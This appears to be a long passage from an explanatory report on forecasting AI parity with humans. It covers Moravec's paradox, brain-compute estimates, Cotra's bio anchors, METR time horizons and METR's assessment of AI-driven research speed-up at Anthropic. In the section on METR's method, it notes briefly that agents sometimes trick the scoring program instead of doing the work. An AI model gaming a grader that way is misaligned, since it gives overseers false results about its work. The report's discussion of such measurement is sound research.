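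His third objection is that computer vision was also once a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) made software much better at recognizing objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas before *Mind Children* appeared, but needed faster chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so its reputation for being hard should not reassure anyone.

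A defender of Moravec can answer the first objection by limiting the claim to tasks people are paid to do, rather than all conceivable tasks. AI researchers didn't choose the list of American occupations, and when Eloundou and colleagues rated those occupations for exposure to AI, better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. This is only modest support, because pay is a crude measure of difficulty and the ratings are about language models, not robots. But it suggests that the pattern isn't purely a product of what researchers find interesting.

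The vision example partly favors Moravec, since he had always said that more computing power would solve perception. The recent evidence on reasoning is mixed. Machines have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but a computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics is a closed domain much as chess is. Narayanan expects failures like the two AI-run research projects that the original researchers rejected. The finding that AI is more persuasive than expert humans is harder for him to explain, because persuasion has no fixed rules.

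### Data and feedback as rival explanations

Two other explanations for Moravec's paradox don't rely on evolution. One is the amount of training data, which was plentiful for language models and scarce for robots. The other is how easy it is to check whether an attempt worked. Narayanan suggests this is one reason legal reasoning is harder for AI than chess, since nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

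The three explanations lead to different expectations about what machines will match first.

| Explanation | Hard for machines | First to reach parity | A fact that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Old, unconscious skills | Cognition, well before dexterity | Machines mastered image recognition and running before handwork, though eyes and legs are older than hands |
| Training data | Tasks that leave no record | Cognition, until someone records enough movement | GPT-6 Astra learned games for which it had no examples |
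| Ease of checking | Tasks where success is slow to appear or open to dispute | Neither as a whole: math, code and running come early, management and housework late | Language models write and persuade well, though software can't reliably mark an essay |

How easily results can be checked explains the order of progress within physical skills better than evolution does. A simulator can detect whether a running robot fell and measure how far it got, so engineers can automate millions of attempts. Peeling an orange is much harder to simulate. The argument that training data matters rests on Physical Intelligence's comparison, in which the model with broad training on robot data did far better at household tasks.

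Evolution may still be an indirect cause of the delay, if data on these skills is missing because they are old and unconscious. But companies can pay people to record the movements. Dexterity would then trail cognition by however long the recording takes, and knowing that it evolved over a billion years would help little in predicting the delay.

Machines might match humans at some physical tasks before they match them at all desk work. If the main bottleneck is checking whether work was done well, machines could learn to clean kitchens before they learn to run a research program, since anyone can see whether a kitchen is clean. The common expectation that machines will match humans at cognitive work before physical work is most secure for mathematics, programming and other work with clear answers.

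### Whether thinking needs a body

Some roboticists drew a stronger conclusion from the same evolutionary history. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) that AI researchers had started with the wrong abilities. An elephant is plainly intelligent although it can't play chess. Brooks wanted researchers to build simple robots that sensed and acted in the real world and then add more complex abilities, because he thought a program's symbols had to be grounded in physical experience. He expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple once a machine could cope with its surroundings.

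Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a machine having a body. He says human-level intelligence needs a world model, which a system uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. He thinks language models can't learn a good enough one from text, and wants systems to learn from video by predicting the important features of a scene instead of every pixel.

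LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Moravec estimated that one retina detects about 10 million edges and movements a second, or nearly 600 trillion over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what a child sees changes little from moment to moment. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so human intelligence can't depend on visual data in particular.

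The results of 2026 count heavily against the strong claim that cognition requires a body. Systems without bodies have solved open mathematical problems. Astra also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, which required it to find out how a grid of colored squares responded to its actions, although such a grid is far simpler than a physical setting like a kitchen. Even GPT-5 got nearly full marks for general knowledge, which includes some everyday physics.

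Brooks and LeCun have a better case on physical skill. In Physical Intelligence's comparison, the weaker model had learned from plenty of images and text but lacked broad experience with robots. The robotics companies that start from video models are closer to LeCun's approach, though he objects to predicting every pixel. Physical experience seems necessary for handling objects but unnecessary for much desk work. It might also improve judgment in open-ended research, but no experiment has yet shown that.

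### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec thought perception was hard because it took an enormous amount of computing, so he expected faster computers to solve it eventually. This view was unusual when he was a student in the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed because his computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated that computers were a million times too weak to match a human nervous system and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

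Moravec's 1998 calculation starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that did a job similar to the retina's.

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
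3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

In the 2008 version, Moravec scaled up from the retina by weight. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry. Multiplying the retina's figure by 75,000 gives 75 trillion, which he rounded up to the same 100 trillion.

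Moravec checked his estimate against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had been ten times as fast, a third might have seemed plausible too.

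To get a date, Moravec assumed that machines with human abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers available to AI researchers did about 500 million instructions a second in 1998, so they needed to become 200,000 times faster, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. That would happen around 2016 if speed doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, as it did in the 1980s. Moravec predicted the 2020s, with home computers reaching that speed before 2030.

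Moravec was about right on speed. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for gamers that does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its price is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. He also expected memory to keep pace with speed, and it didn't. He put the brain's storage at 100 trillion bytes, while the card holds 24 billion, about 4,000 times less.

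Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if computers had enough power to match the whole brain and robots still lacked some human or animal skill. That would mean brains have some ability that computers lack. Robots' difficulty with handling unfamiliar objects today doesn't show this, because the test assumes that they have had the right software and training, and they haven't had the training data. His estimate of the brain's computing power could also be too low.

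Moravec's theory also conflicts with the sizes of recent AI models. If reasoning needed little computing and perception needed a lot, models that reason should be smaller than models that control robots, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Physical Intelligence's first robot model had about 3 billion. This shows that abstract reasoning took a lot of computing for the machines that finally learned it. It doesn't settle how much computing dexterity needs, because robot models might grow much larger if there were more data to train them on.

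### Carlsmith's range for running a mind

Joseph Carlsmith revisited the question for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, multiplication or similar step. He gives his estimates in powers of ten because they span a wide range. In this notation, Moravec's 100 trillion is 10¹⁴, a 1 followed by 14 zeros.

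He asked how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a brain can do, not the minimum needed. A more efficient design than the brain's might need far less.

The method Carlsmith trusted most starts with synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to represent the effect of each signal, the total for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's other kinds of signaling probably wouldn't add much, but he called the learning figure a significant source of uncertainty.

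Carlsmith also tried Moravec's approach but found a weak step in it, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling those up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He gave this result little weight because the networks may be much less efficient than they could be.

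Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Ordinary computers erase information as they calculate, and each erasure uses a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer of this kind running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The limit isn't strict, because brains don't have to work this way. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

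Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic AI developers use. By Carlsmith's best guess, a single chip could therefore run a program as capable as a person. If such a program needed 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it would take a hundred chips, and if it needed 10²¹, it would take a million, which is on the scale of the largest data centers. He stressed that this does not mean such a program will exist soon, because someone first has to create it.

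### Cotra's estimates for training one

Developers create modern AI software by training it, which involves running a model an enormous number of times. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when a company could afford it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from cognitive parity, although Cotra had in mind a system that could do most remote work.

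For her main estimates, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities:

Training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to handle as much information as a person handles in one second. Cotra estimated that the model would need about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain, because its design might be less efficient. The number of data points needed to train the model depends on its size, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

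Cotra was most uncertain about the middle quantity, which she calls the effective horizon length. It is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take years for learning to manage a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median of 10³¹ FLOP implies roughly 3 × 10¹³ data points (10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹). With a horizon of a year, the median rises to 10³⁸ FLOP.

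Cotra added three estimates, or "anchors", based on other facts about biology. Epoch AI's guide to her report lists the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain does in growing up, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
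| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

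The lifetime anchor shows how much judgment goes into these numbers. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised this total a thousandfold because AI systems learn inefficiently. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. She then raised it again, to 10²⁸, because a lower figure implied that systems that already existed should have been close to transforming the world.

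Her doubts about the genome anchor were based on what AI could do at the time. She calculated that if a genome-sized set of parameters were enough, training a system to learn new video games as a person does would cost about $2.25 million. Nobody had trained such a system, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. Astra has since learned new games, but it presumably used far more computing than $2.25 million would have bought, so its success doesn't make the anchor more plausible.

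*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the evolution anchor counts only what happened in nervous systems. Repeating evolution in a computer would also require simulating an environment for the animals, which could take more computation. The anchor may therefore not be a safe upper limit, even though evolution did produce human intelligence.

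To turn these totals into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run could rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She estimated a probability of about 8% that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called the date of affordable training a proxy and said transformative AI could come earlier or later. In 2022 she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she decided that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

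Training a model takes so much more computation than running it that confusing the two ruins a forecast. A training run of 10³¹ FLOP would use enough computation to run the finished model for about 30 million years at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A data center that finished the training in 100 days could then run more than 100 million copies at human speed, if it had enough memory, so the first machine to match people could be followed by many copies within a day.

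### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from ever larger training runs. He thinks her forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. She had relied on a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, which means the computing needed halves in under eight months. Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of her model least.

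Effective computing, which combines more computing with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributes to Cotra's forecast. If we start from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and ignore limits on spending, the faster rate moves the date for reaching the medium-horizon anchor from 2041 to 2031, and the date for the evolution anchor from 2052 to 2037.

Companies seldom publish how much computing they use. Not counting gains from better algorithms, the computing used for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which suggests that the largest training runs of 2026 used between 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. That is hundreds of times the computing a human brain does while growing up, so the lifetime anchor without Cotra's adjustments was clearly too low. Because algorithms have improved for six years, matching those runs with the methods of 2020 would take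 perhaps 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 10 to 100 times below the short-horizon anchor.

The short-horizon anchor remains untested, because no training run has reached 10³¹ FLOP. Alexander thinks it is already refuted, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and aren't yet AGI. But he confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience needed for feedback during training. A model that trains on short predictions may learn to do long tasks.

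These corrections come from John Crox's report card on a successor to Cotra's model. He found that the successor gives a date of 2030 with the newer numbers. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. The match isn't independent support, though, because Crox corrected the model in hindsight, using the same rapid progress that shaped current opinion.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" (2021). He saw no reason why brains and AI systems should need similar amounts of computing, since they work differently. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compared this to building airplanes, which nobody could do in 1900 however much material they had, but which people could do by 1920 because they had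 learned how.

Forecasts of this kind had usually been too early, but Yudkowsky thought Cotra's was probably too late. *Bio Anchors*, an index of Alexander's writing, quotes a summary in which Yudkowsky argues that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. If training is included, the computation required is somewhere between that of a childhood and that of all of evolution, a range too wide to give a useful date. He also argues that researchers would keep looking for shortcuts, so if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one first.

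One reply is that Cotra's estimate never depended on AI resembling a brain in detail. Epoch AI's guide describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route, so the date when it becomes affordable is a kind of soft upper limit, and a better method would bring the date forward. This reply supports the late end of the forecast, but it also supports Yudkowsky's main point that the anchors can't rule out an early arrival.

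Alexander replies that no revolution has come. Progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends in computing and efficiency. He considers the reasoning models of 2024, which compute for longer before they answer, too small a change to be Yudkowsky's new paradigm. Someone more sympathetic to Yudkowsky could disagree, and the dispute can't be clearly settled because nobody defined a new paradigm in advance. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late, but the main reason so far has been faster progress with existing methods.

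### Why enough hardware does not fix a date

Moravec's strongest insight was that AI researchers had too little computing power. By his account, the computers available to most of them stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. In an exchange about Moravec's paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest, if progress depended on the power available to each one (Hanson and Moravec 1998). AI companies have since concentrated enormous computing power in a few laboratories while also hiring more researchers, and the results support Moravec.

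Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned much of this work at Open Philanthropy, draws two conclusions on his blog Cold Takes that require fewer assumptions than Cotra's dates. He argues that AI models will probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so, and that if the trends continue, even Cotra's highest estimate of the computing power needed will probably become affordable this century. Both conclusions are reasons to doubt that human-level AI is far off, but neither implies a particular decade.

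Uncertainty about how much computing is needed matters less while effective computing is growing fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by about one year, and going from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor takes less than 13 years. But that pace depends on companies spending much more on each generation of models, which they can't do forever. If effective computing only doubled each year, the same increase would take 43 years.

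Unlimited chips would also not supply the missing recordings of manual work or a quick way to grade a research plan. Computing power can partly make up for both, through simulation and models that evaluate other models' work, but nobody knows how far. Cotra's formula includes the number of data points and assumes that developers can always obtain them. They mostly could for text and code, but they can't yet for much of the work that machines still do badly.

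## Extrapolating measured progress, and whether AI is speeding it up

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power depend on a guess about how much computing is enough. A more direct method is to measure what AI systems can already do, plot the results by date and extend the line. The best-known such measurement is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

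### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures a task's length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length, which keeps one very slow person from distorting it. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

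METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it use a computer and work through many steps. The agent tries each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs, because agents sometimes trick the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. It can be written as

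P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.58. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks.

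The curve is very shallow, so small changes in success rate move the horizon a long way. An agent that improves from 40% to 50% on tasks of a given length has roughly doubled its horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If the curve held at 99% success, which nobody has checked, Opus 4.5's horizon at that level would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

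A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
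|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of these figures come from the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, which has more long tasks. This is why Opus 4.5 does slightly better here than in its first results. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table's values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

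The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting date of the fit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January update gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. After the correction, the fitted times were about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, according to a chart by Dror Poleg. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a four-month doubling time by 8, and an 89-day doubling time by 17.

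The fastest rate may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies had been using little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can't grow faster than the total does. The essay predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.

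*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

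The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, which makes any trend starting that year look faster. But the easy stretch doesn't fully explain the speed-up, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025 and the horizon still grew about twelvefold over the following year, doubling roughly every 100 days.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for this series. Long tasks are hard to include because a person needs more than two working weeks to attempt a 100-hour task. With so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures determines where the curve falls to 50%, and the curve's shallow slope magnifies the error. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound.

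METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

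### When the line reaches a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To extrapolate to it, divide 167 by the current horizon, count the doublings and multiply by the doubling time:

Time needed = doubling time × log₂(167 / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon has to grow about 14-fold from there, or 3.8 doublings, which would take 338 days at 89 days per doubling.

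The same calculation works for the 80% horizon. The highest value METR has measured is about 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview in March 2026, and a one-month horizon is 5.75 doublings away.

| Doubling time | A month at 50% success | A month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Summer 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 207 days (the older trend) | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |

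The dates also depend on the starting point. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was an unusually large jump. If the extrapolation started instead from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 63 minutes, measured before METR's correction, the three dates would be late 2027, summer 2028 and spring 2030.

All six dates in the table are within about three years, so even the slow trend implies large changes in software work soon, if it continues. But completing a month-long software task would still be a long way from cognitive parity:

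- METR's tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
- The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project may finish far sooner, so "a month" may be much less than a month of that employee's work.
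- The tasks are clean. They have clear instructions, an automatic check and nobody to negotiate with. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running a test.

A 50% horizon of a month also means that half of attempts at month-long tasks fail. A firm can accept that if the failures are easy to spot, but checking a month's worth of work can take days. Separate tasks, however long, don't test lasting memory, which models still lack.

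### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend covers more kinds of test. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. A strong result on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than the same result on an easy one, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out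 of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

That acceleration happened in 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year, close to that faster rate, so among released models its growth sped up once and then held steady.

The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five ECI points, so 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. This is only partly independent confirmation, since both measures draw on the same models and similar skills. No score on the index represents human ability, so extending its trend can't give a date for parity unless someone decides which score would count.

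### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Released models show the pace of progress only after a delay, because companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was already speeding up AI development. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

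METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic declined a few of its data requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

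The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

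The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of analysis method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible explanation METR gives for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the early period, and a company that is catching up with the leaders can speed up even if no one has found a faster way to do research.

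Anthropic's estimates were lower, though they rose quickly. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a few new models can move the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, a few more could move it again in either direction.

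### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration now, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% figure is a judgment, and little of its basis is public.

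Staff reports suggest a much bigger effect. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a more formal survey of model use gave little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

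Counting code avoids relying on opinions but has other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The estimate depends heavily on how well code can substitute for the rest of the work, and it would be much smaller using Demirer and colleagues' figures for ordinary software.

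Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. METR says that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

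In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but it gave readers the impression of a smaller effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

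Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from seeming to progress quickly. But its own public estimates were lower than METR's, which is some evidence against exaggeration.

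McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. By November 24, Anthropic was warning that it is very close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, better successors, according to a TechCrunch headline listed in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR's findings describe an earlier stage. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

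### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its dates sharply forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.
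- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

TED-AI is a stricter standard than cognitive parity because it requires machines to beat the best people, not just match typical ones. All the forecasters in the group think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given the earliest dates in the group, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

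The group used several simple models and one complicated one.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | How much more work staff say AI lets them do, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
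| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI that improves AI, without more computing power | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Forecasts based on the automation ratings depend heavily on the assumed curve. Anthropic rated Claude as leading under 1% of its AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in February 2028. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end, and a standard S-curve through the same two points reaches about 92% by February 2027. Two data points can't distinguish between these curves, and Anthropic used its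 own models to make the ratings. Even 100% on this measure would not be SAR, because an AI that leads a project under supervision may still depend on the supervisor's judgment.

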